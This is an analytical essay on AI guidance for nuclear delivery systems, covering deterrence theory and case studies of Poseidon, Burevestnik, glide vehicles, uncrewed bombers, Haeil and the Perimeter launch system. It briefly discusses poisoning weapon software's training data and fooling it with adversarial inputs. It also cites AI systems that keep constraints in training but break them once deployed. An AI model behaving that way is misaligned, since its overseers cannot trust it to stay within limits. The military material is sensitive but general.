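# AI-guided missiles and drones as delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction

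## Delivery systems and what deterrence asks of them

AI-guided delivery systems are missiles, aircraft and underwater drones that can carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and rely on software, instead of a crew or a fixed flight plan, to find their way. Militaries have automated parts of their nuclear forces since the 1960s. Advances in machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, now let a weapon do more on its own after launch. Whether that makes nuclear war more or less likely depends a good deal on what states need their nuclear weapons to do. Strategists worked out much of what states need from them in the late 1950s, with bombers and the first long-range missiles in mind.

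In 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to settle which weapons fell outside its remit. The definition covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990). In the usage note *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, a former Pentagon arms-control official recalls that officials there tried to discourage the term in the early 1990s because nuclear weapons were orders of magnitude more destructive than the rest. Nuclear weapons dominate the debate about delivery partly because of this difference and partly because the theory of deterrence developed around them.

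### Vehicles and platforms

A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target and does not return. A launch platform releases the vehicle and may return. Submarines that fire ballistic missiles and bombers that drop bombs are both launch platforms.

Whether a delivery system can be recalled matters more once software steers it. An uncrewed bomber might patrol for many hours in peacetime with a warhead aboard, and its commanders could order it home. A ballistic missile flies once, for half an hour or less, and nobody can call it back. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses both cases: nuclear-armed uncrewed aircraft with long endurance, and torpedoes that evade defences or select targets by themselves. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, is the best-known candidate for such a torpedo.

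### Striking back

Deterrence means persuading an adversary to leave things as they are. *Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik, 2026) traces the usual distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial to the civilian theorists who took up nuclear strategy after the Second World War. Punishment threatens the attacker with harm, for instance to its cities, while denial removes the benefit of attacking, for instance by making the attack fail. Theorists in this tradition generally prefer denial where it is feasible, because the same forces remain useful in war if deterrence fails.

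Deterring a nuclear attack by defending against it is often not feasible. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a multi-megaton bomb, and found the prospect discouraging. Nuclear deterrence has therefore relied on the threat of punishment, and a state can retaliate only with the forces that survive the other side's attack.

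Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND Corporation paper, made this the central requirement of deterrence: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He called this a capability to strike second, now known as second strike. He was arguing against a reassuring view, quoted from the journalist Richard Rovere, that aggression would still be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never reach their targets. Even if they were dispersed and heavily sheltered, he estimated that any one of them had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Any already in the air would have to fly through alerted defences.

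A count of weapons before a war reveals little about a force's ability to retaliate. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must operate through years of peace at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms. It must survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must then reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so a force with an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles would deliver only about a third of its weapons (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

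AI guidance mainly affects how a weapon flies, gets past defences and hits its target, as well as the risk of accidents in peacetime. Letting a computer give the order to fire, which happens at an earlier stage, is a separate proposal with different dangers.

Wohlstetter also warned about forecasts. His colleagues had reviewed early claims for missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost always optimistic ones. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Early claims for autonomous weapons call for similar caution.

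Confidence in a second strike may also determine which states adopt the new software. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident they could retaliate have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while states in doubt have more. He concedes that it is too early in the integration of AI to test this. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, point out that a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, could be enough to convince a state that its future second strike is in danger.

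### The stable balance

Schelling illustrated the danger of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so either may fire in self-defence. Schelling concluded that a balance is stable when "neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". Equal strength is not enough by itself, since two equally matched gunfighters in the Old West each still had every reason to draw first.

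He then put the problem into numbers. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and being the victim of one −*h*. Let *P* be the probability that the other side attacks without good reason, because its leaders are irrational or because somebody makes a mistake. A side that waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A side that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. The *Ph* terms cancel, and waiting is the better choice as long as

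*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, each side tolerates any *P* below 0.5. In Schelling's worked example, a probability of 0.2 on both sides changes neither side's decision, and a probability of 0.8 leads both to attack. Fear does not build up gradually between the two, which surprised Schelling because he had set out to model a gradual build-up.

Fear builds on both sides once warning systems can make mistakes. A frightened state needs less evidence to treat a radar mark as a bomber, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for one and retaliate. Its adversary knows this, becomes more frightened, and lowers its own standard of evidence.

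Schelling also considered the case where a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q*, the same on both sides. The condition then becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*. He drew the odd conclusion that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise. The inequality is far too simple to predict a war, but it helps distinguish two complaints that critics of autonomous weapons tend to conflate. The first is that a weapon better at hitting the other side's missiles on the ground raises *Q*, and the second is that a weapon more likely to go off by mistake raises *P*. A weapon that helps its owner's retaliatory force survive has the benefit of lowering the enemy's *Q*.

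Counterforce is an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or industry. Schelling showed how much it depends on the odds that a single missile destroys its target. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. The attacker must then fire just over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. On these assumptions, larger arsenals make deterrence more stable, which complicates the case for disarmament. But if each attacking missile has a nine in ten chance, 800 of them, one for each target, would leave about 80 of an arsenal of 800, too few to retaliate.

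This reasoning contradicts some ordinary moral intuitions. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive" because it gives its owner no reason to shoot first, whereas one that can find and destroy missiles and bombers does give its owner a reason to. He thought Americans should be reassured if both sides had undetectable submarines carrying missiles like Polaris, then the new American submarine missile. He wrote that the navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed.

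### Narrow and broad stability

First-strike stability, as Schelling described it, means that neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. The wider term, strategic stability, has no agreed meaning. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) reports a survey of its uses by Edward Warner, the US Secretary of Defense's representative at the New START talks. In the narrow use, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their arsenals. Broader uses extend to the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even to generally harmonious relations. The Soviet Union and the United States stayed close to the narrow use in 1990, when they pledged to make their forces more survivable and to reduce "incentives for a nuclear first strike" (quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*). Christopher Ford argues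 for the broader view in *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (New Paradigms Forum).

Critics of the narrow concept say that countries go to war over politics, and seldom because of the characteristics of their missiles. Wohlstetter himself argued this in 1988, in work with Stephen Prowse. Acton accepts the point but argues that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it still matters a great deal whether either side feels pressed to fire first. He also concedes that Cold War modellers concentrated on silos and accuracy because they could quantify them, and left out panic, bad advice and poor communication.

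The narrow definition is more useful for judging a weapon, with some allowance for pressure to escalate. A guidance system would change little under a definition that includes trade and diplomacy.

States do not always want stability. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, compares Schelling's writing on the stable balance with a memo Schelling wrote for President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" rather than to win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official in those years, later objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, the Americans would reply with twelve, and eventually someone would decide to gain the advantage by launching a first strike. Gavin finds Schelling's two positions hard to reconcile, and American governments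 followed both. A state may therefore want a weapon because it makes a crisis more dangerous.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to, and must never work otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never demand. The related term "surety" means assurance that a weapon is safe, secure and under authorised human control.

Deterrence requires weapons that fire when ordered and only when ordered, and these two requirements conflict. A lock or a second key-holder guards against unauthorised use, but can also fail or cause delay when the order is real. Wohlstetter noticed the same conflict in basing, where scattering weapons widely, with control in many hands, helps them survive an attack but makes accidents more likely. Horowitz and colleagues think automation could help ensure that forces carry out launch orders faithfully, but warn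 that uncrewed platforms might be hacked or slip out of control.

More accidents do not necessarily mean more risk of war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) considered keeping armed bombers constantly in the air and assumed, for the sake of argument, that this caused more accidents than keeping them on the ground. He argued that with part of its force safe in flight, the United States would feel less pressure to react to an ambiguous alarm, and the Soviet Union, knowing that, could be calmer too.

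### Wars that nobody planned

Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a malfunction, a human error, or a loss of control over forces. Schelling took an example from Pat Frank's novel *Alas, Babylon*, in which an air-to-air rocket misses its target and lands on the Syrian port of Latakia.

Horowitz and colleagues define inadvertent escalation as an intentional act that crosses an adversary's red line without the actor realizing it. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its own pilots, unaware that the other side relies on that radar to warn of a nuclear attack.

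In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two others fighting, whether or not it means to. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, as Schelling summarises the plot, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, the Americans and British make gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Today the third party might be a hacker who takes over someone else's drone.

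In each case a person still has to decide to go to war. "Accidents do not cause war," Schelling wrote. "Decisions cause war." In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Horowitz calls the incident the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly led to nuclear war. Petrov was assessing a warning, and people have less opportunity to reconsider once a weapon is in flight.

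That leaves six questions about any nuclear weapon steered by software. Would it reach its intended target? Could its owners prevent it from launching without an order, or stop it after launch? Would it survive a first strike and get through the defences? Would it threaten the other side's missiles enough to tempt one side to strike first? Could an adversary who detected it approaching tell whether its warhead was nuclear? Would a threat to use it be more or less credible with no crew on board?

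## What counts as AI guidance, tested on actual weapons

Answering any of these questions requires knowing what the software aboard a particular weapon does, which governments seldom disclose. The word "autonomous" helps little, because writers have applied it both to ballistic missiles that follow a course set before launch and to robot bombers that nobody has built. It also doesn't distinguish how engineers produced the software from which tasks it performs.

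### Rules and learning

The older way to automate a weapon is to write rules for it. An autopilot follows instructions that an engineer worked out in advance, such as "if the nose drops below this angle, raise it". Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call this rules-based AI and give autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants as examples. They wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Hruby had earlier run Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons.

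With machine learning, a program can learn to tell destroyers from ferries by training on many thousands of labelled pictures of ships, and its output is a probability. Programmers don't have to specify what a destroyer looks like, which is useful when the description would be too hard to write.

A rules-based system fails in situations its rules don't cover, and a learning system fails when it encounters something unlike its training examples. The learning system may report high confidence even as it fails. Engineers can look for gaps in a rules-based system by reading its rules. They can also read every number inside a neural network, the usual form of machine learning today, but may still be unable to explain why the numbers have the values they do.

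Nuclear forces have used rules-based automation for decades. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues expected them to adopt machine learning late, because an adversary could fool it with doctored inputs or corrupt its training data, and because cautious government bureaucracies would not want to be the first to apply it to nuclear weapons. AI has advanced enormously since then, which weakens any argument that the technology is immature. The argument from caution has held up better, since no government is known to have given machine learning control of a nuclear weapon's steering.

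### Seven jobs for software

The jobs that software may take over run roughly from the humblest to the most consequential:

1. **Holding a course.** The software keeps the weapon on a path that people fixed before launch, correcting for wind, current or uneven thrust.
2. **Correcting position.** It works out where the weapon actually is, for instance from satellite signals, the stars or the ground below, and steers it back to the plan.
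3. **Changing route.** It departs from the plan, perhaps to go round an obstacle or an interceptor.
4. **Recognising a target.** It checks what the sensors pick up against the thing that people sent the weapon to hit.
5. **Choosing a target.** It picks among several candidates, or finds one that nobody specified.
6. **Loitering or returning.** It keeps the weapon waiting for an order or an opportunity, or brings it home unused.
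7. **Releasing the weapon.** It drops the bomb or sets off the warhead on its own assessment of the situation, without a person's order or a condition that people set in advance.

Guidance counts as AI here if the software does more than follow a fixed plan, and the minimum is that it can change the route. A missile that corrects its position by the stars does not qualify, because it still follows the path its planners set to the destination they chose. Once software can change the route, planners still know the destination but no longer know the path, and if it can also choose the target, they may not know the destination either.

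Weapons don't have to acquire these abilities in order. A torpedo could lie on the seabed for months without being able to recognise anything. The abilities also don't all require machine learning. A simple rule can change a route ("if something blocks the way, turn left"), but recognising a ship from any angle and in any light is very hard without machine learning. We therefore learn little from a claim that a missile "uses AI" unless we know what the AI is used for.

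Manoeuvres are especially easy to misread. A weapon that weaves in flight may be reacting to a threat or following a pre-programmed route, and an observer cannot tell which from radar. Much of the reputation for intelligence of several weapons below comes from turns that planners could have programmed in advance.

### Why a ballistic missile fails the test

Hruby and Miller start from a common definition of lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control. They write that a fully autonomous nuclear system would be able to change trajectory, detect and avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target, loiter, or return home, all without human involvement. In August 2021 they concluded that no nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle met this standard.

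A ballistic missile is not autonomous in Hruby and Miller's sense, even though it has no contact with any human after launch and onboard software keeps it on its trajectory. People selected the target and the course in advance and programmed both into the missile. Of the functions on the list, it performs only course-holding and, in some designs, position correction.

Horowitz and colleagues use "full autonomy" more broadly, for a system that performs its tasks without human supervision for a period of time. A ballistic missile in flight seems to qualify. Both the broader and narrower definitions are defensible, but a treaty against "fully autonomous nuclear weapons" would ban every intercontinental missile under the broader one and no existing weapon under the narrower one.

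Hruby and Miller's wording is also ambiguous, because it connects the abilities with "or". If any one ability is enough, then a glide vehicle that swerves by itself to avoid an interceptor is fully autonomous. If a weapon needs all of them, no missile can qualify, since missiles do not return, and the test applies only to uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Their verdicts on particular weapons suggest something close to this stricter reading, since they accept that a weapon may have some autonomy but still decline to call it full.

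The large arsenals still rely mainly on ballistic missiles, and Russia is still introducing new ones. Its heavy Sarmat missile, which replaces a Cold War design, appears to be nearing combat duty despite years of delay and failed tests. *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026) bases this on satellite imagery that the International Institute for Strategic Studies analysed in November. *Russian Submarine Generalissimus Suvorov Launches Bulava Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the submarine fired a Bulava, Russia's newer sea-based missile, in October. These missiles are relevant to the debate about AI guidance only as the existing weapons that more ambitious ones would supplement.

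### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 24 metres long, too big for an ordinary submarine to carry. Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018, together with the Burevestnik cruise missile. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that he justified both as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

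The most important test so far took place on 28 October 2025, if Putin's account is right. He said that, for the first time in a single test, a submarine had launched Poseidon with a booster engine and the weapon's reactor had then started up and driven it for a certain time. No independent confirmation had appeared when TWZ published *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) the next day. Outsiders had seen few of the ship and aircraft movements that usually accompany such a test, though one analyst noticed six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has tested many weapons. Earlier trials had been more modest. In January 2023, the state news agency TASS reported "throw tests" in which the submarine Belgorod ejected mock-ups, probably with no reactor running.

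Progress since then has mostly concerned the submarines. Belgorod, in service since 2022, can carry six Poseidons but also does many other jobs. Khabarovsk, the first submarine built to carry them, put to sea on 17 August 2026, six years after the navy had planned to have it in service. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, took the date from Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. He reports that work on a second boat, Orenburg, began in 2025 and that nobody outside the programme knows whether a third is under construction. *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese digest of an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, says Russian experts expect the navy to receive Khabarovsk within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030. Four submarines with six weapons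 each would carry 24, while an earlier TASS figure of 32 assumed eight on each boat.

Published estimates of the yield of Poseidon's warhead range from 2 to 100 megatons. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a briefing from the Hertie School in Berlin, reports that most experts consider 2 megatons the most realistic figure, and could not find the source of the larger one. He also doubts tabloid claims that the weapon could cause a radioactive tsunami. A 1996 American government study found that an explosion in shallow water turns only about 5 per cent of its energy into waves.

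Even at 2 megatons, Poseidon's warhead would have some 130 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so its software would not have to guide it precisely to a harbour. Hruby and Miller inferred that Poseidon probably sets out with a predetermined place to explode. They judged it semi-autonomous but said they could not verify this.

Lemmer describes two very different weapons that would fit the known facts. One leaves its submarine and travels straight to a city programmed in advance, with no further communication. The other roams the oceans by itself, in regular contact with its commanders, until they order it to attack. The first would only need to hold a course and correct its position. The second would also have to loiter, and over months at sea it would surely have to change its route.

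Some Russian press accounts have credited Poseidon with using artificial intelligence to evade pursuers. The military expert Dmitry Boltenkov said in the Izvestia article that it can wait motionless in the ocean and set off as soon as it receives a signal.

The naval analyst H. I. Sutton thinks people greatly overstate how much Poseidon is a drone. In Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, he argues that if it were an underwater drone with unlimited range, Russia could launch it from a pier instead of paying for an enormous submarine to carry it. A drone would also have little use for Poseidon's high speed and great depth. It would need a buoyancy system and small thrusters to move slowly, and a leaked schematic suggests that Poseidon has no buoyancy system. Sutton also noticed that Russian media often illustrate stories about Poseidon with pictures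 of Harpsichord, a much smaller battery-powered drone, which has probably added to the confusion.

Sutton has the better evidence, because people can photograph a launch tube and a hull. But his argument is about the body of the weapon, and it only implies that simple routing software would be enough. A torpedo like the one he describes could follow a planned track and check its position occasionally.

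Boltenkov's claim may be compatible with that. Waiting for a signal requires a receiver but no machine learning. Lemmer mentions rumours of such a seabed version, known as Skif, which special surface ships would tend. Evading a pursuer is a much larger claim, since the software would have to detect another vessel, work out that it was hostile and abandon the planned route. Putin's description of the 2025 test mentions a booster and a reactor but not evasion.

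The Russian defence ministry went further in July 2018, saying that Poseidon would be able to fight groups of warships led by aircraft carriers. Because carriers move and Poseidon takes days to cross an ocean, it would have to receive updates on the way or follow the ships with its own sonar. Lemmer notes that either could reveal it, and some analysts doubt the anti-ship role for that reason. Hruby and Miller saw one advantage in the design, since a reactor can supply the electricity for heavy computing. Poseidon would still need the sensors, training data and algorithms. The French think tank Ifri (2026) judged in March that the shift from automation to autonomy in underwater drones generally was "still in its infancy". No published evidence shows that Russia is ahead of the field, though a secret programme could be.

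### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which in principle would let it stay in the air for days. A prototype exploded at a test range on the White Sea in August 2019, killing five scientists.

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, said at a meeting with Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. That is about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. Putin said at the same meeting that the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile and prepare the infrastructure for it, seven years after it was unveiled. Liang and Karamitsu note that the imagery analyst Decker Eveleth found a possible launch site in 2024, beside a nuclear warhead store at Vologda.

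In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said they thought they had worked out how the missile flies. One analyst quoted in *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) called it "almost certainly a terrible idea", though not an impossible one. Two months later, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight and record test data, turned up on Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) describes this as a possible sign of another launch. Russia does not appear to have announced a completed flight since.

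The best public clue to the software is Gerasimov's word "prescribed". He told Putin that the missile had "completed all prescribed vertical and horizontal maneuvers", and offered this as proof that it could get past air and missile defences. Flying a complicated course for 15 hours is a real achievement, but if the manoeuvres were prescribed, the missile was following a course its planners had set.

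Russian announcements have also suggested that Burevestnik could loiter or change its route. Hruby and Miller found no published details of the technology for either. They thought such flights would need a lot of sensing and software, and very thorough testing, because a failure would crash both a reactor and a warhead.

### Glide vehicles

A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle up and releases it, and the vehicle then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Unlike an ordinary warhead, it turns as it glides, which can lead people to assume that AI is steering it.

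Russia announced in December 2019 that its first regiment armed with Avangard, a nuclear glide vehicle, had gone on duty. Among the weapons mentioned in connection with AI guidance, Avangard has the clearest nuclear role and the longest service. There is little evidence about its software. Hruby and Miller wrote that it could have some limited autonomy, but that observers did not believe it had full or sophisticated autonomy. A flight plan with preprogrammed turns would explain everything that Avangard is publicly known to do.

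China paraded its DF-ZF glide vehicle in 2019 on the DF-17 medium-range missile, and the US Defense Department has dated the first deployment to 2020. Outside analysts widely speculate that the vehicle is dual-capable, meaning able to carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that it is at least partly autonomous. Chinese officials have confirmed neither. Because China has never stated what it intends for autonomy in nuclear weapons, Hruby and Miller had to reason from related research, including Chinese work on using AI to control glide vehicles more precisely.

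### Aircraft with nobody aboard

Aircraft come closer to passing the test for full autonomy than missiles do, because an uncrewed aircraft has to find its way home.

The plainest example is the American B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber designed for both nuclear and conventional missions. The US Air Force has been flying it in tests, with crews, since November 2023. The plans that Hruby and Miller describe include an option to fly it without a crew, but only on conventional missions. Every nuclear mission would remain under human control. If the uncrewed option is developed, the same aircraft could presumably change its route and return home by itself on one mission, then carry a crew and a nuclear bomb on the next. Only a policy would then keep AI guidance out of nuclear missions, and a later government could reverse it without building anything new.

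Less is known about the Chinese GJ-11 Sharp Sword, a stealth combat drone that also appeared in the 2019 parade. Hruby and Miller cite "some evidence" that China uses AI for autonomy in the GJ-11, as well as in two cruise missiles that can strike targets on land and in a large underwater vehicle called the HSU-001. A combat drone plainly needs capable software, so the doubt, unlike with the DF-ZF, is about whether the GJ-11 has a nuclear role, which has not been publicly confirmed. Chinese displays of drone swarms, with more than 1,000 vehicles in 2017 and more than 3,000 in 2021, show skill in coordinating small machines but have no evident link to nuclear forces.

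Russian talk of an uncrewed nuclear bomber goes back to at least 2012, when Anatoly Zhikharev, then commander of the country's long-range aviation, spoke of such an aircraft for the 2040s. This was an aspiration, and there was no prototype. The remark is interesting mainly because a senior officer responsible for nuclear bombers was willing to consider one without a crew, which is very different from the American position on the B-21.

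### North Korea's underwater drone

In March 2023 North Korean state media announced the test of an "underwater nuclear attack drone" called Haeil, the Korean word for tsunami. They said the drone had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres before setting off a test warhead. North Korea made further announcements, including one in January 2024 about a version named Haeil-5-23. South Korea's military suggested that the North had exaggerated or invented its claims.

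North Korea has disclosed nothing about Haeil's guidance system, but its first announcement said the drone had followed oval and figure-of-eight courses. Engineers set such patterns in advance to add up distance inside a small test area. If the announcement is accurate, the drone can hold a course for two and a half days. Haeil resembles Poseidon in purpose, but there is no sign that it has the nuclear propulsion that gives Poseidon its range, so it would have to start much closer to its target.

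The table sets what the public record supports beside what people have claimed or guessed.

| Weapon | Position in late 2026 | What the record supports | Claim or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | In service; Sarmat apparently close to it | Holding a course, correcting position | None of note |
| Poseidon | On trial; first purpose-built submarine at sea | Running under its own power, by Putin's account | Waiting for a signal, evading pursuers, tracking ships |
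| Burevestnik | On trial; no announced flight since October 2025 | Prescribed manoeuvres, by Gerasimov's account | Loitering, changing route |
| Avangard | In service since 2019 | Gliding and turning | Some limited autonomy |
| DF-ZF | In service on the DF-17; nuclear role unconfirmed | Gliding and turning | Partial autonomy |
| B-21 | Flight tests with crews | Plan for uncrewed flight on conventional missions | None for nuclear missions |
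| GJ-11 | Shown in public; no confirmed nuclear role | Some evidence of AI for autonomy | A nuclear mission |
| Haeil | Tested, according to North Korea | Preset loops, by state media's account | Anything beyond that |
| Russian uncrewed bomber | An idea for the 2040s | Nothing | The whole aircraft |

### Perimeter and the order to fire

Perimeter is the only known system that comes close to automated launch, in which a computer gives the order to fire. The Soviet Union deployed it in 1986, according to Hruby and Miller.

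Soviet planners feared that an attack might kill the country's leaders, or cut them off, before they could order retaliation. Perimeter addressed this risk with a network of sensors that monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected explosions and communication with the leadership had failed, a waiting period began. Unless somebody deactivated the system in that time, it transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then send up communication rockets, which would broadcast launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

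On this description, Perimeter was one step short of automated launch, because the officers in the bunker still had to act. Its logic was also a chain of if-then conditions, with no machine learning. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter as a backup to Kazbek, its main system for commanding nuclear forces. Some media reports claim Perimeter now uses AI, but nobody has confirmed this.

Some Americans have wanted to go further. The military educators Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system with predetermined responses that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces, arguing that missiles now leave a president too little time. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, suggested instead that the president decide while the missiles were in the air what should happen if they turned out to be real. The forces would act only hours later, after several confirmed nuclear explosions.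 American governments have so far insisted on keeping people involved in the decision.

Perimeter shows that automated launch and AI guidance depend little on each other. The missiles at the end of its launch chain followed preset courses to preset targets. A state could automate almost the whole decision to retaliate even if its weapons can only hold a course. It could also build a torpedo that can navigate the oceans by itself for a year but attacks only on a human order.

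Errors in launch decisions would also differ from errors in guidance. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, has suggested that Perimeter might mistake a meteorite strike for a nuclear attack, which could lead to a large salvo of missiles that all work correctly. Faulty guidance sends a weapon to the wrong place, even if the launch order was proper.

A loitering weapon could combine AI guidance with a retaliation system like Perimeter. Its designers have to decide what it should do if its commanders permanently stop communicating. If it shuts down or goes home, the decision to attack stays with people. If it attacks, it acts as a small version of Perimeter without the officers in a bunker. Lemmer's list of open questions includes whether anyone could recall Poseidon after launch. Its instructions for a lost signal, if it has any, are just as unclear.

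### How much AI guidance exists today

The nuclear weapons now in service are known to hold a course and, in many cases, correct their position, as they have for decades. Avangard can also turn in flight. No public evidence establishes that any of them changes its route autonomously, recognises or chooses a target, or uses machine learning to steer. Claims of more advanced guidance concern Poseidon and Burevestnik, which Russia is still testing, and aircraft whose uncrewed versions have no confirmed nuclear role.

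This finding covers only the public record, which shows new hardware more reliably than new software. Analysts learned that Khabarovsk had sailed because a submarine cannot leave a shipyard unobserved. But a state could give a missile already in service the ability to change its own route, and satellite photographs would look the same. Hruby and Miller remarked that AI seemed to be entering nuclear weapons more slowly than other military fields, "or perhaps more covertly", and outsiders have no good way to tell which is true.

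They expected states to find better manoeuvring and automatic target recognition attractive and to adopt both at least in part, with fully autonomous systems taking longer. They thought improved defences or shrinking stockpiles would add to the appeal. Their forecasts were for five and ten years ahead. When the first five years ended in August 2026, no nuclear power had confirmed giving a nuclear weapon the ability to recognise its own target.

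## Whether the weapon arrives as ordered

Wohlstetter's six hurdles describe a whole retaliatory force, through years of peace and then a war. A single weapon that has been properly ordered into use has to do only five things. It must survive until launch, launch successfully, navigate to its target, get through any defences and function on arrival. Its reliability is the probability that it does all five.

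Engineers often use "reliability" in a narrower sense that excludes anything the enemy does. Flight tests can measure only this kind of reliability, and only part of it, because the missile carries no live warhead. Published test records mostly cover launch and navigation.

AI guidance mainly affects navigation and the ability to get past defenses, and it helps more when these are less reliable to begin with. If a missile's navigation works 98 times in 100, perfect navigation would bring at most two more missiles in every hundred to their targets, while bad software could cause all hundred to fail. The potential benefit is much larger for a cruise missile that goes astray half the time under jamming.

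### Where software helps and where it hurts

Many cruise missiles and drones navigate by satellite, and an enemy can jam or fake the signal. Software that compares the ground below with stored images could navigate without satellites. Ballistic missiles would gain little from this because they already steer by instruments that measure their own acceleration, and some also check their position against the stars. In a 2021 survey of the technology, Hruby and Miller listed planning a route without satellite positioning among the tasks that algorithms still did unreliably.

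Weapons can also resist jamming without AI. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian electronic warfare, and the researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) credit modernised satellite equipment. If engineers can make satellite navigation this much harder to disrupt, there is less reason to replace it with a less familiar system.

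AI would probably also help a weapon cope with surprises. A weapon following a fixed plan cannot respond to a storm or a blocked channel that its planners did not foresee. Hruby and Miller note that, with enough training data, machine learning typically covers many more conditions than hand-written rules do. They add that even rules-based software can outperform people at jobs that need constant attention, because it works consistently and without breaks. That would be useful on a patrol lasting days.

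The proviso about training data is serious for nuclear weapons, because nobody has recorded what a missile's sensors would detect in a nuclear war. A retaliatory weapon might set out through smoke from the first strike and arrive over a landscape already changed by its own side's warheads. Retaliation could therefore produce many of the unfamiliar scenes on which learning systems tend to fail. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a study of drone computing, describes a related problem it calls "elusive constraints", which are limits that an AI system respects in training but violates in new situations, so that its developers discover the problem only after they have deployed it.

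A defender can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Researchers have often shown that a program can misclassify an image after a change too slight for a person to notice. A defender who knew how a weapon recognised its surroundings might exploit this weakness, although fooling a fast-moving weapon in bad weather is much harder than fooling a program in a laboratory.

Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a mistake in the weapon's software that, according to Hruby and Miller, is often hard to detect until it happens. The mistake is in every weapon that carries the software, whereas a deceptive input has to be in the right place when the weapon passes.

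### Ten weapons and one flaw

Suppose a state has ten weapons, each of which reaches its target with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It can expect eight to arrive. The chance that none arrives is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

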